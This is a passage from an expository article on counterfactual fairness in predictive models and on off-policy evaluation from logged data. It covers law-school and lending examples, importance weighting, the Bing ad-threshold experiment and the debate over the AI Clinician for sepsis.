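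If the insurer instead subtracts 2 × group from the preference, the score is 3 − 2 = 1 in the actual world and 1 − 0 = 1 in the counterfactual one. An ordinary regression on both preference and group will make this correction automatically. But the insurer must then record its customers' race and use it in the formula, and Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025) point out in *Counterfactual Situation Testing* that many models are not allowed to take a protected attribute as an input.

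Including the protected attribute in a regression does not always make its predictions fair. In another of Kusner and colleagues' examples, a city predicts arrests. Segregation has affected where people live, and the police make more arrests in the areas they patrol more. Suppose that patrols = 2 × group + U and arrests = U + 0.5 × patrols, where U stands for a resident's other circumstances. For a resident of group 1 with a patrol level of 3, U is 1, and a regression on patrols and group correctly predicts 2.5 arrests. In group 0, the same resident would have a patrol level of 1 and a prediction of 1.5. The regression is accurate because it reproduces the unequal policing, whereas a fair predictor has to use U alone.

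### Learning a fair predictor

Nobody observes U directly, so Kusner and colleagues' learning algorithm infers it. The algorithm needs a causal model and ordinary training data, and works as follows:

1. For each person in the data, use the causal model to infer their background factors. The evidence usually fits a range of values, so draw several samples from that range.
2. Make one copy of the person's record for each sample, and add the sample to it.
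3. Train a model to predict the outcome from the sampled background factors and any recorded variables that the attribute doesn't affect.
4. For a new person, infer the background factors in the same way and average the predictions over the samples.

Kusner and colleagues tried this on data from 21,790 students at 163 law schools. As in the earlier example of the five students, which used the same data, the goal was to predict first-year grades. The researchers assumed that race and sex affect earlier grades, exam scores and first-year grades, so no recorded variable was safe to use.

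They built two fair predictors. The first assumes that a hidden factor, which they call knowledge, affects all three results and is independent of race and sex. It infers each student's knowledge and predicts from that. The second makes a stronger assumption, that each result is an average for the student's race and sex plus a personal difference. It subtracts the averages and predicts from the differences. The table compares both with two ordinary predictors. The error is the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and actual values.

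| Predictor | What it uses | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | Earlier grades, exam score, race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | Earlier grades and exam score | 0.894 |
| Fair, hidden factor | Inferred knowledge | 0.929 |
| Fair, differences | Grades and exam score minus the averages | 0.918 |

The fair predictors' errors were 6 and 5 per cent larger than those of the predictor that used everything. To test the two ordinary predictors for fairness, Kusner and colleagues assumed the hidden-factor model was true and used it to simulate the same students with a different race or sex. Changing race shifted the predictions of both, though less for the one that left race out. Changing sex made little difference because sex has only a weak effect on grades and exam scores in the fitted model.

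This experiment measures the loss of accuracy but doesn't test the causal model. If knowledge doesn't exist as the model defines it, the "fair" predictors may not be fair, and the simulation can't reveal that.

### The price in accuracy

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness by Combining Factual and Counterfactual Predictions*, worked out the smallest possible loss. They assume that the background factors are independent of the attribute and that a person's record and group exactly determine those factors. The best fair prediction then averages the best ordinary model's predictions for the actual person and for their counterfactual self, each weighted by its group's share of the population. In the policing example, with groups of equal size, the fair prediction is the average of 2.5 and 1.5, which is 2 whichever group the resident belongs to.

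The average squared error rises by at least

variance of A × average of (expected outcome in group 1 − expected outcome in group 0)²

where both expected outcomes are for the same background factors. With equal groups coded 0 and 1, the variance of A is 0.25. In the policing example the outcomes differ by 1, so the error rises by 0.25. In the red-car example they don't differ, so fairness costs nothing. Accuracy suffers only when the group itself affects the recorded outcome.

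Whether this loss matters depends on what the records measure. If arrest records reflect unequal policing, a predictor that matches them less closely may be a better guide to behaviour. The loss is harder to dismiss when the outcome is a real default. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, considers a business owner whose customers are prejudiced. A fair score excludes the effect of that prejudice, but the business may still fail because of it. Silva, who helped write the original definition, suggests that public funds or tax incentives for banks could cover part of the cost of failure. That seems a reasonable policy for a government, but a lender can't adopt it alone.

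Zhou and colleagues also show that small errors in estimated counterfactuals cause only limited unfairness. Suppose a predictor changes by at most 0.05 for each exam point, and the estimated counterfactual scores are never wrong by more than 2 points. Changing someone's group can then change the averaged prediction by at most 0.1 on average. This limit depends on how wrong the estimates are, which is hard to know.

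### Allowing some effects

Counterfactual fairness as first defined removes every effect of the protected attribute, which can be too strict. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus et al., 2018) discusses graduate admissions at the University of California, Berkeley, which in 1973 admitted about 44.3 per cent of the men who applied and 34.6 per cent of the women. Each department admitted men and women at about the same rate, but women applied more often to the most selective departments. If applicants choose their department freely, one might accept this effect of sex and object only if a department rates women lower because they are women.

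Path-specific versions of counterfactual fairness make this possible. The analyst draws the causal paths from the attribute to the decision, labels each one fair or unfair, and lets the counterfactual change spread only along the unfair paths. In the Berkeley example, the applicant's sex changes but their choice of department stays the same, so a fair predictor may use the department but not sex itself.

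Data cannot determine which causal paths are fair. The researchers who analysed the Berkeley figures concluded that women were "shunted by their socialisation and education" towards crowded and poorly funded fields. Someone who gives socialisation and education more weight than free choice could accept the same causal diagram but call the path through department unfair.

Several methods can then remove the unfair effects. One trains the predictor under the constraint that these effects add up to zero. It doesn't need full causal equations, but it discards information from every variable on an unfair path. Another subtracts the estimated unfair effect from an ordinary prediction. A third infers the background factors and trains the predictor on them, as in the original algorithm. Loftus and colleagues prefer this method because it keeps more of the information in the records.

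### Comparing a complainant with other people

A court hearing a discrimination claim usually wants to know whether the complainant's case fits a pattern. Situation testing checks for one by comparing the decisions on similar people in each group. If a lender refused a woman, the test compares its decisions on the women whose salary and balance are closest to hers with its decisions on the men whose salary and balance are closest to hers.

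Alvarez and Ruggieri object that if being a woman has lowered her salary, men with the same salary aren't really her equals. Their counterfactual situation testing keeps the comparison group of women but takes the men closest to her counterfactual self, whom a causal model describes. If p₁ is the share of the k women whom the lender refused and p₂ is the share of the k men, the evidence of discrimination is p₁ − p₂. Its lower confidence limit, at the usual 5 per cent level, is

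p₁ − p₂ − 1.645 × √[(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)) / k]

and a case counts as statistically significant if this is above zero.

They tried the method on 5,000 simulated loan applicants, 1,712 of them women, using the toy lender's rule. The simulation lowered women's salaries by $15,000 on average and also lowered their balances. They then used the real law-school data with a made-up admission rule, a weighted sum of grades and exam scores. Neither rule uses sex or race. The table shows how many people each method flagged with 15 neighbours in each group, with the number of significant cases in brackets.

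| Method | Loans, women | Law school, non-white applicants | Law school, women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary situation testing | 55 (44) | 33 (28) | 77 (57) |
| Counterfactual situation testing | 288 (272) | 256 (244) | 78 (43) |
| Counterfactual fairness | 376 (241) | 231 (190) | 56 (20) |
| Counterfactual situation testing, with the complainant and their counterfactual self added to the groups | 420 (272) | 286 (244) | 99 (54) |

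The counterfactual fairness row counts people the rule refused but whose counterfactual selves it would have accepted. Comparing them with their neighbours shows how typical each case is. In one flagged loan case, the lender refused all the women and all 15 real men in the comparison, so the only acceptance was the complainant's counterfactual self. The difference in refusal rates was 6 percentage points, with a lower limit of −4, so this complainant has little evidence of a pattern.

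The last method also flags people whom counterfactual fairness doesn't. In one such case, the lender refused half the women and none of the men, and the lower limit was 29 points. Alvarez and Ruggieri take cases like this as evidence that a model can discriminate even when it is counterfactually fair. But under their definitions, this woman must have got the loan. Her counterfactual self got it, so the pair would have counted as unfair if she had been refused. She therefore has no refusal to complain about, though a regulator might want to know about the pattern the result reveals among women near the threshold.

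The method can also test combinations of attributes. When Alvarez and Ruggieri tested the law-school rule for race and sex separately, they found eight non-white women who were disadvantaged on both tests. When they treated non-white women as a single group, they found 130 who were disadvantaged. For most of the additional women, sex alone made almost no difference, with average refusal rates of 96 per cent among the women and 94 per cent among the men. A woman in that position would lose if she had to prove race and sex discrimination separately, and according to Alvarez and Ruggieri, EU law recognises only discrimination that is proved this way.

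The counts depend heavily on the settings. With 250 neighbours rather than 15, the second method flags 534 women in the loan data, up from 288. The 5 per cent standard also applies to each woman separately, so 1,712 tests could produce up to about 86 significant results by chance. Because the simulation put women at a disadvantage, a method that corrects for it was bound to find more cases. Alvarez and Ruggieri accept that this can sound like a self-fulfilling prophecy, and that a lender could still justify using salary and balance as a business need.

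### Causal models that fit the same data

All these methods need a causal model, and several models often fit the same records. Loftus and colleagues give the example of police who stop people and search them for drugs, and whose records show that drug possession differs by race. One explanation is that race affects drug possession. Another is that the police stop some people because of their race and others because of signs associated with drug use. Race and drug possession can then be related among the people stopped, even if they are unrelated in the city as a whole. The police could distinguish between these explanations by stopping people at random.

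Other differences are impossible to test by experiment, as in the earlier proof that nobody can guarantee recourse without the true equations. Silva describes a case where each person has two scores, the one they would get in group 0 and the one they would get in group 1. Suppose both scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. No data can reveal the correlation between them, because we can never observe both scores for the same person.

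If the correlation between a person's scores in the two groups is 1, someone who scored 2 in group 0 would also have scored 2 in group 1. If it is 0.5, they would have scored 1 on average, with a standard deviation of about 0.87. If it is 0, their actual score gives no information about what they would have scored in group 1. A predictor that reports the score is counterfactually fair if the correlation is 1 and unfair otherwise, but the data look the same in every case.

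Kusner and colleagues had already acknowledged this in their original paper. They call the untestable parts of a causal model conjectures, which researchers should revise as new evidence arrives, and mention a method that requires approximate fairness under several competing models at once. This method protects only against the models it includes, and it may reduce accuracy further because a predictor that must be fair under more models has fewer ways to use the data.

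Some recent work relies on a language model to supply the causal knowledge. Anderson and colleagues had a model rewrite records for their steering experiments. They told it to avoid stereotypes but gave it no causal rules. They checked the results against a causal structure they had estimated from the data, but don't treat that check as evidence of exact causal effects.

### Is it just equal averages?

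Demographic parity requires predictions to have the same distribution in every group. A lender, for example, would have to approve the same share of men as of women. Anyone can check this from the records without a causal model. In 2023 Lucas Rosenblatt and R. Teal Witter argued that counterfactual fairness is basically equivalent to demographic parity, which would make the causal models unnecessary.

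Silva replies that neither condition implies the other. Counterfactual fairness does lead to parity in the simplest case, such as the red-car example, where a predictor uses only background factors that are independent of the group, so its predictions have the same distribution in both groups. But a fair predictor may also use variables that are related to the group without being effects of it. If one racial group is older on average and race doesn't affect age, a predictor that uses age can be counterfactually fair and still give the groups different average predictions. Path-specific versions can also leave a gap between groups, since they deliberately allow some effects of the protected attribute.

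Parity doesn't guarantee counterfactual fairness either. Loftus and colleagues give an extreme example in which half of all people would get a favourable prediction only if they were in group 1, and the other half only if they were in group 0. Half of each group gets a favourable prediction, so parity holds, but changing anyone's group would reverse their prediction.

Silva traces the mistake to the proof, which treats a mathematical construct as a real cause. Parity can be enough if we assume that people would keep exactly the same position relative to others in either group, but the conclusion then depends entirely on that strong causal assumption. Silva is right about the logic, but many examples of counterfactual fairness make this assumption, including the red car and the law-school predictor based on differences, so the two criteria may often coincide in practice.

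Silva also answers an objection from Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic, who imagine an applicant with a disability that halves the time they can study. If the applicant still earns average grades, they must be exceptional, but a counterfactually fair predictor might treat them as average. Silva's solution is to combine each person's actual score with the score they would have had if their disability status were different. Suppose the disability lowers anyone's score by 10 points, and two applicants each score 150. The one with the disability would have scored 160 without it, and the other would have scored 140 with it. Averaging each person's two scores gives 155 and 145, so the predictor rates the first applicant higher. The size of this advantage depends entirely on the 10-point effect, which has to come from the causal model.

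### Applying it to generated text

A language model can generate many facts about a person, and each may affect the next. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) gives the example of an analyst who needs made-up applicants to test an employment service. The analyst asks for a story about a 40-year-old woman, including her education, job and salary. The story should not reflect any direct effect of sex on job or salary, but it may reflect effects that come through education.

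The system first identifies the variables in the request and uses survey data to estimate how they vary together. It takes a causal diagram from a library or asks a language model to propose one. The analyst chooses which effects to remove, and the system adjusts the data accordingly. It then draws one record from the adjusted data and has the language model write a story that matches it. The adjustment keeps people's ranks, so a woman who earns more than 70 per cent of comparable women gets a salary higher than that of 70 per cent of comparable men. Keeping ranks relies on the same untestable assumption as setting the correlation between a person's two scores to 1.

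Okanović and colleagues tested four language models on outcomes that included salary, diabetes and marijuana use. When they removed all effects of the protected attribute, along with associations due to characteristics such as age, the gap between groups was consistent with zero in all 20 comparisons. When they allowed effects through education, part of the salary gap remained, as intended.

The four models gave similar results, unsurprisingly, since the system chooses the facts and the language model only writes them up. The tests measured only the facts that another language model extracted from the stories. Okanović and colleagues acknowledge that a story could have the right salary and still describe the woman in stereotyped terms.

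Other methods for text are also described as counterfactual fairness but make a simpler change. *COFT* (2026) runs a model on two versions of a prompt, the original and a copy that hides words such as racial or gendered terms. At each step it blends the two sets of scores for the next word and accepts only words that are likely in both versions. Demir and colleagues' training method starts from Kusner and colleagues' definition, but both it and *COFT* are closer to a paired test, since neither changes the address or the schooling along with the race.

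### Whether "the same person of another race" means anything

The most basic objection is that there may be no fact about what someone would have been like with a different race or sex. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (Kasirzadeh and Smart, 2021) discusses an applicant, Nora, who learns that she would have got a loan if she had not been Latina. To judge this, we have to imagine a Nora who isn't Latina. It is unclear what has changed if she has the same family, first language and neighbourhood, or why she is still the same person if all of those are different.

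The legal scholar Issa Kohler-Hausmann had earlier argued that the counterfactual model is the wrong way to detect discrimination, because race is partly made up of the social facts that a causal model treats as its effects. Being unmarried is part of what being a bachelor means, so it makes no sense to measure the effect of one on the other. Similarly, if being Black in a segregated city partly consists of being shut out of certain neighbourhoods, a causal diagram with an arrow from race to neighbourhood misdescribes the relationship. Kohler-Hausmann and Lily Hu later suggested that it might be better for diagrams to show what a social category consists of instead of what it causes.

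Kasirzadeh and Smart add that counterfactual fairness also faces the old problem of defining similarity between possible worlds, since different definitions can lead to opposite verdicts. They would still allow counterfactuals, but want developers to state the choices and value judgements behind them.

One of their criticisms seems to apply to paired tests rather than counterfactual fairness, because they describe changing someone's race while everything else about the person stays the same. Counterfactual fairness lets grades and addresses change too, which Alvarez and Ruggieri say its critics overlook. However, this doesn't answer Kohler-Hausmann's objection, because letting grades change in response to race still treats them as an effect of race.

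Kusner and colleagues reply that "race" in a causal model is shorthand for many narrower interventions. Each might be possible alone, even if nobody could carry out all of them together. For example, changing the name on a job application is an intervention on the race that an employer perceives. Silva agrees that race has many aspects, but says this does not prevent any of them from being a cause.

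This reply is enough for paired tests, because an auditor can change a name and see whether the decision changes without a theory of what race is. It is also enough for other specific questions, such as what an applicant's grades would have been at a better-funded school. That question has a clear meaning, though it may be hard to answer.

The objection is much stronger against the full version of counterfactual fairness, which has to separate everything that belongs to someone's race from everything that belongs to the person. In practice, modelers do this by naming whatever race and sex don't explain. Kusner and colleagues did so with 38,609 records of men whom New York police stopped in 2014. They modeled arrests, searches and the use of force as effects of race and a hidden factor they call "criminality", which they assume is independent of race. They say they don't claim a solid theoretical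 basis for the model. The same equations would fit the data equally well if someone called the factor "how suspicious the officer found him".

This suggests reading a counterfactually fair score as a proposal about which disadvantages a decision should correct for, and by how much. Alvarez and Ruggieri similarly say that there is no ground truth for the causal model, and that the people involved should agree on one. That may work well for a university designing its own admissions policy. It is less useful to someone suing a lender, because the lender has a strong incentive to reject the plaintiff's model and propose another.

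## Estimating from past records how an untried strategy would have done

A lender can compare two lending rules by trying both, but trials are slow and expensive. Bottou and colleagues say that testing a change to Bing's ad system typically takes a couple of months and requires a complete working version of it. Trying out a bad treatment policy in a hospital could kill patients.

Off-policy evaluation uses existing records to estimate the average result of an untried policy, called the target policy. The policy that produced the records is called the logging policy.

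### Why simple comparisons mislead

The obvious approach, looking up how well each action turned out, can go wrong. Bottou and colleagues illustrate this with figures from a 1986 study of 700 patients with kidney stones. Half had open surgery, and the other half had a less invasive operation.

| Success rate | All patients | Small stones | Large stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open surgery | 78% (273 of 350) | 93% (81 of 87) | 73% (192 of 263) |
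| Less invasive operation | 83% (289 of 350) | 87% (234 of 270) | 69% (55 of 80) |

The less invasive operation had the better overall success rate, yet surgery did better for both small and large stones. This is possible because doctors gave surgery to 77 per cent of the patients with large stones, which are harder to treat, and to only 24 per cent of those with small stones. Stone size is a confounder, meaning it affects both the choice of action and the result.

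We can estimate how each treatment would have done for all 700 patients by averaging its success rates for small and large stones, weighted by how common each size was (51 per cent small, 49 per cent large). This gives 83 per cent for surgery and 78 per cent for the other operation, almost exactly the reverse of the overall figures.

That correction is possible only because the size of the stones was recorded. If doctors also considered something that isn't in the records, the corrected figures could also be wrong. Having a computer pick actions at random avoids this problem, because its choices don't depend on anything about the case, recorded or not.

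### Weighting the records

The logging policy doesn't have to choose every action equally often. As long as the records include the probability of each choice, we can correct for it by importance weighting, which multiplies each recorded result by

weight = target policy's probability of the action / logging policy's probability of the action

and then averages over all the records. If the logging policy takes an action with probability p, that action appears in a share p of the records, and the weight divides by p. The two cancel, leaving the action's average result multiplied by how often the target policy would take it.

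Suppose a logging policy chose action A with probability 0.8 and action B with probability 0.2, and we want to know how well always choosing B would have worked.

| Action | Times taken | Successes | Weight | Weighted successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 0 / 0.8 = 0 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 / 0.2 = 5 | 5 |

The estimated success rate for B is 5 weighted successes in 10 cases, or 0.5, compared with a recorded rate of 0.3. But the estimate comes entirely from the two cases in which the logging policy took B. If the one success had been a failure, the estimate would have been 0, and if both attempts had succeeded, it would have been 1. With one success in two attempts, a 95 per cent confidence interval for B's true success rate runs from about 1 to 99 per cent.

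A common measure of this problem is the effective sample size:

(sum of the weights)² / sum of the squared weights

For "always B" the effective sample size is 10² / 50 = 2. A policy that chose A and B equally often would have weights of 0.625 and 2.5, an estimate of 0.375 and an effective sample size of 6.4. The closer the target policy is to the logging policy, the more we can learn about it from the records.

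Weighting also needs overlap: in each situation, the logging policy must have had some chance of taking any action the target policy might take. The toy lender never lent to applicants below its bar, so the weight for lending to them would be 1 divided by 0.

Estimates can even be impossibly high. If the logging policy had chosen B three times and B had succeeded each time, the formula would give a success rate of 1.5. Dividing by the sum of the weights (15) instead of the number of cases (10) reduces this to 1. Many researchers use this self-normalised version, which varies less but is slightly biased. Bottou and colleagues warn that the self-normalised version gives wrong answers when the records leave some situations poorly explored.

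### Too few records or too little exploration

An action that the logging policy almost never took gets a very large weight, so one lucky case can dominate the estimate. Bottou and colleagues handle this by clipping, which here means setting any weight above a limit to zero. They got consistent results using the fifth-largest weight in the data as the limit.

We can use the average weight to estimate how much clipping leaves out. Over many records, the unclipped weights should average 1. If they average 0.9 after clipping, the records barely cover about a tenth of what the target policy would do. If results range from 0 to 1, that tenth could add anything between 0 and 0.1 to the estimate.

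This gives two confidence intervals. Suppose the clipped estimate is 0.40, give or take 0.02 for chance. The outer interval, from 0.38 to 0.42, reflects the limited number of records. The inner interval, from 0.40 to 0.50, reflects the lack of exploration. Together they give a range from 0.38 to 0.52. More records from the same logging policy would narrow the outer interval but do little for the inner one, which narrows only if the logging policy takes the underexplored actions more often.

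In the ten-case example, a limit of 4 would discard both of the B cases. The average weight would fall to 0 and the inner interval would run from 0 to 1, so we would learn nothing about "always B" from the records. We could learn little from two cases even without the limit.

### The Bing experiment

Bottou and colleagues tested the method on the thresholds that decide which ads appear above Bing's search results. An ad that scores too low goes to the sidebar, where fewer people notice it. For each page, the system multiplied the thresholds by a random number that averaged 1 and fell between 0.52 and 1.74 in 95 per cent of cases. They collected records of 22 million result pages over five weeks.

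The researchers used these records to estimate how many ads would have appeared above the results, and how many clicks and how much revenue those ads would have brought in, if the thresholds had been higher or lower. To check the estimates, they ran a second group of pages over the same period with the thresholds cut by about 18 per cent, and the results closely matched the predictions. That cut was well within the range that the random multipliers had explored, and the inner intervals grew sharply outside that range.

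The randomised pages had slightly more ads above the results than pages from the unmodified system, but clicks and revenue did not differ significantly. Analysts could also use the same records to answer questions that nobody had planned for, such as what would happen if the thresholds depended on the search query.

Users see the ads but not the scores behind them, so when many thresholds would produce the same page, it doesn't matter to their clicks which one was drawn. If the logging policy would have produced a page 22 per cent of the time and the target policy 34 per cent, that page's weight can be 34/22, or about 1.5. Weighting pages this way let the researchers make accurate estimates for a much wider range of thresholds from the same data.

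### Adding a prediction

Another way to estimate a policy's results is to train a model to predict the result of each action. This makes use of every record, but the estimate is wrong if the model is wrong. A doubly robust estimator starts from the model's prediction and uses weighting only to correct its errors:

estimate = average predicted result under the target policy + average of weight × (actual result − predicted result)

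If the predictions are good, the errors are small, so large weights distort the estimate less. The estimate is right on average if either the probabilities or the predictions are right. If the probabilities are right, the second term cancels any error in the predictions, and if the predictions are right, the second term averages zero whatever the weights are. If both are wrong, the estimate may be wrong on average.

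Suppose a model predicts that B succeeds 40 per cent of the time. In the ten-case example, the correction is (5 × 0.6 − 5 × 0.4) / 10 = 0.1, so the estimate is 0.4 + 0.1 = 0.5, as before. The two methods differ when the logging policy takes B more or less often than expected. If it had taken B three times and succeeded once, plain weighting would still give 0.5, while the doubly robust estimate would be 0.3, closer to the observed success rate of one in three.

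### When decisions come in sequences

Bing's system made one random draw per page. Weighting gets much harder when a decision has several parts, because the weights multiply. *Large-scale Validation of Counterfactual Learning Methods* (Lefortier, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) released records of over 103 million ads from the advertising company Criteo. Each ad showed between one and six products, which the system chose partly at random, one after another. The average of 1 divided by the chosen ad's probability was 12 for ads with one product and 3.5 billion for ads with six.

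Lefortier and colleagues also checked the average of the weights, which should be 1 for any target policy. An average far from 1 shows that something is wrong. For ads with three or more products, the average was below 1 once the target policy made at least a quarter of its choices completely at random, and the 99 per cent confidence intervals didn't include 1. Even with one product, the interval for a completely random policy ran from 0.970 to 0.994. The researchers decided to compare learning methods only on one-product ads.

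Medical treatment can involve many more decisions. If a doctor chooses between two equally likely actions 20 times, there are 2²⁰ possible sequences, so about one record in a million matches any fixed plan. That record gets a weight of about a million, and the rest get zero.

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) examines this problem in the treatment of sepsis, a reaction to infection that damages the organs. Every four hours, doctors decide how much intravenous fluid to give and how much of a vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure. With five levels of each, there are 25 options. The researchers had records of 19,275 patients, with an average of 13 decisions each, and the only result was whether the patient survived, recorded at the end. If each decision had independently had a 50% chance of matching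 the target policy, only about two of those patients would have had exactly the treatment it recommends.

The researchers used reinforcement learning, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward, to learn a treatment policy from the records. The learned policy tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Nearly all of those patients had received aggressive treatment and many had died, so the algorithm estimated a higher reward for minimal treatment, which doctors had rarely tried on them.

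The evaluation methods couldn't reliably catch such mistakes. Survival was worth 100 points and death −100, but some unweighted estimates were many orders of magnitude outside that range. A method based entirely on a model of the patients rated the learned policy at about 70, even though saving every patient in the usual time would have scored only about 50 because later rewards counted for less. The weighted methods gave more believable scores, but these varied so much that the learned policy, the doctors, random treatment and no treatment were hard to tell apart.

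### The AI Clinician

Later in 2018, several of the same researchers published a system that became the main example in this debate. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues sorted each four-hour period of a patient's stay into one of 750 states and learned a policy for choosing among 25 treatments in each state. They used self-normalised weighting to evaluate the policy on 79,073 admissions from a separate set of hospitals. The AI Clinician scored 84.5 and the doctors 56.9, again on a scale from −100 to 100. On average, it recommended less fluid and more vasopressor than the doctors gave.

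Komorowski and colleagues also found that mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give the recommended doses. But that comparison has the same weakness as the overall kidney-stone figures, because the severity of a patient's illness affects both the doses given and the chance of survival.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019), in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, noticed that in the published results, a policy of never giving either drug had also scored higher than the doctors in most of the 500 models the original researchers built. They argued that the evaluation ignored hard cases. When a very sick patient died despite good treatment, the death counted against the doctors, but it hardly counted against an AI policy that would have done something different.

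They also objected to the four-hour periods. Vasopressors work almost at once, so a patient's blood pressure can collapse and recover within a single period. The record may then show a normal average pressure and a dose of vasopressor, and a program could learn from this to give the drug to people who don't need it. When Jeter and colleagues built their own version, they found a patient whose blood pressure stayed low for hours while the program recommended no treatment.

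In *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) replied that this was a different model, trained on only 5,366 patients, and that one patient proves nothing. They agreed that the score for giving no drugs reflected only the healthiest patients, since weighting discards everyone who received a drug. But they denied that this affected the AI Clinician, which used more vasopressor than the doctors. They added that the AI Clinician avoided very rare treatments, and that in 513 of the 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended treatment more than 5 per cent of the time.

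They are right that the AI Clinician isn't just a policy of withholding drugs, and that a single patient is weak evidence. But in explaining the no-drug score, they concede that the method can rank a terrible policy above the doctors. Dividing by the sum of the weights makes this worse, because it makes a result for the patients who remain look as if it applied to everyone. The 5 per cent figure is not very reassuring either, because it applies to one decision at a time. If doctors choose each recommended treatment 5 per cent of the time, only one patient in 3.2 million will receive five of them in a row.

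Komorowski and colleagues also reported that their model of the patients predicted a mortality of 22.47 per cent, when the real figure was 22.5. The match is good, but both figures are for doctors' usual treatment, so the comparison doesn't test the model's predictions for the AI Clinician's treatments.

The score of 84.5 is weak evidence that the AI Clinician's advice is good, though none of this shows that the advice is bad. Komorowski and colleagues wrote that the system was "nowhere near ready" to recommend doses directly to patients. Some of them later joined a different kind of check. *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022) defined four clinical hazards in sepsis treatment as part of a safety assessment of the system.

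More data doesn't necessarily help. *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement* (2026) uses a registry of 129,000 patients to evaluate policies for preventing blood clots after a stroke. In one evaluation with 44,894 patients, the largest weight was 980 trillion and the effective sample size was 93.6, or 0.21 per cent of the actual sample size. A common rule of thumb is that it should be at least 10 per cent.

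### What would have happened to one patient

Doctors who review a proposed treatment policy may want to know which patients it would have saved and which it would have killed. Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, use a structural causal model to estimate how each patient's course might have gone under the new policy, given how it actually went. The differences between the estimated and actual outcomes add up to the policy's overall advantage, so doctors can check the cases with the largest differences first against the patients' notes.

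As with recourse and fairness, different causal models can fit the same data but give different answers. Oberst and Sontag give an example with four possible outcomes.

| Probability | Outcome 1 | Outcome 2 | Outcome 3 | Outcome 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual treatment | 25% | 25% | 30% | 20% |
| Alternative | 0% | 25% | 25% | 50% |

Suppose a patient had outcome 2. One model that matches the table exactly gives each patient a hidden number between 0 and 100 and assigns ranges of it to the outcomes in order. Outcome 2 covers 25 to 50 under the actual treatment, so this patient's number is in that range. Under the alternative, outcome 3 covers 25 to 50, so the patient would have had outcome 3. Another model also matches the table exactly but assigns the ranges in the order 1, 2, 4, 3. Outcome 4 then covers 25 to 75 under the alternative, so the patient would have had outcome 4.

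The first model's answer seems strange, because the alternative makes outcome 3 less likely and leaves outcome 2 as likely as before. Oberst and Sontag rule out such answers with a condition they call counterfactual stability. A patient's outcome can change from 2 to another outcome only if the alternative raises that outcome's probability relative to outcome 2's. Here, the patient's outcome under the alternative could only be 2 or 4.

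Their model satisfies this condition. It adds a random number from the Gumbel distribution to the logarithm of each outcome's probability, and the outcome with the highest total happens. To answer a counterfactual question, a program draws random numbers consistent with the actual outcome and reuses them with the alternative's probabilities. In the example, the patient would have had a 77 per cent chance of outcome 2 again and a 23 per cent chance of outcome 4.

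Counterfactual stability is a reasonable assumption, but as Oberst and Sontag say, it can't be tested with data. This matters less if doctors use the results only to decide which records to read first. In a simulated sepsis ward, the method exposed dangerous assumptions in a learned policy that off-policy evaluation had rated too highly.

### Collecting better records

A company that knows it will want to evaluate new policies can plan its records in advance. Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*, work out which logging policy gives the smallest error. If the designer knows nothing about the target policy or the likely results, choosing every action equally often is the safest option. If the designer knows both, the best probability for each action is proportional to

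target policy's probability × √(probability of success)

Suppose a music service wants to evaluate a policy that recommends two playlists equally often. Users play the first playlist 4 per cent of the times it is recommended, and the second 1 per cent. The square roots of these rates are 0.2 and 0.1, so the service should recommend the first playlist two-thirds of the time. This gives a more precise estimate than recommending the two equally often, and users play 3 per cent of the recommendations instead of 2.5 per cent.

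A service that already knew the success rates wouldn't need the evaluation, but rough estimates of them can help a lot. In one simulation with 10,000 items, the target policy chose among the ten best. When the logging policy chose among the ten items with the highest estimated success rates, 1,000 records gave the same accuracy as 100,000 records from choosing items uniformly at random. However, a logging policy based on rough estimates may leave out items that the target policy would choose.

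In some systems, nobody knows the logging policy's probabilities. At Meta, auctions, filters and business rules all affect which ad a user sees after a model has ranked the candidates. In *Beyond IPS*, Malmir, Radwan and colleagues (2026) estimate the weights by training a classifier to predict which policy an ad display came from. If a display is three times as likely to come from a new policy as from the old one, according to the classifier, its weight is 3. They then use the weights to train a click-prediction model, so that it learns most from the kinds of displays the new policies would produce.

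This method improved the choice between policies in simulation and on real traffic. It can't provide evidence about ads that the old system would almost never show, so Malmir and colleagues also estimate what share of each new policy's output consists of such ads. If the share is too large, they recommend a live test.

Another option is to ask a judge to estimate the results of actions that nobody took. For example, a doctor or a language model might estimate how a patient would have responded to a different drug. *Budgeted Multi-Source Counterfactual Annotation for Off-Policy Evaluation* (Xiang, Eshragh and colleagues, 2026) studies which of these judgements are worth paying for. It uses the judgements only in the prediction part of a doubly robust estimator, so a biased judge makes the final estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

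Buying more judgements can still make the estimate less accurate. Suppose the logging policy took an action 20 per cent of the time, and the records contain ten results for it, half of them successes. Suppose also that a judge's verdicts vary as much as real results do but are 20 percentage points too optimistic on average. By Xiang and colleagues' formula for a single action, three judgements reduce the part of the error that judgements can affect by about 12 per cent, ten leave it unchanged, and more than ten increase it. In tests, their method of spreading the budget reduced the average squared error, compared with buying no judgements, by 20.58 per cent on made-up medical data and by 10.77 per cent on teaching data with judgements from a language model.

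### Choosing exercises for students

Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, used old records to design new policies for how tutoring software chooses the difficulty of each student's next exercise. They had four datasets, the largest with almost 3 million answers from 100,000 students. The software hadn't recorded how likely it was to choose each difficulty, so they estimated those probabilities from how difficulty varied with students' ability. A correct answer earned more points the harder the exercise was, and a wrong answer earned none.

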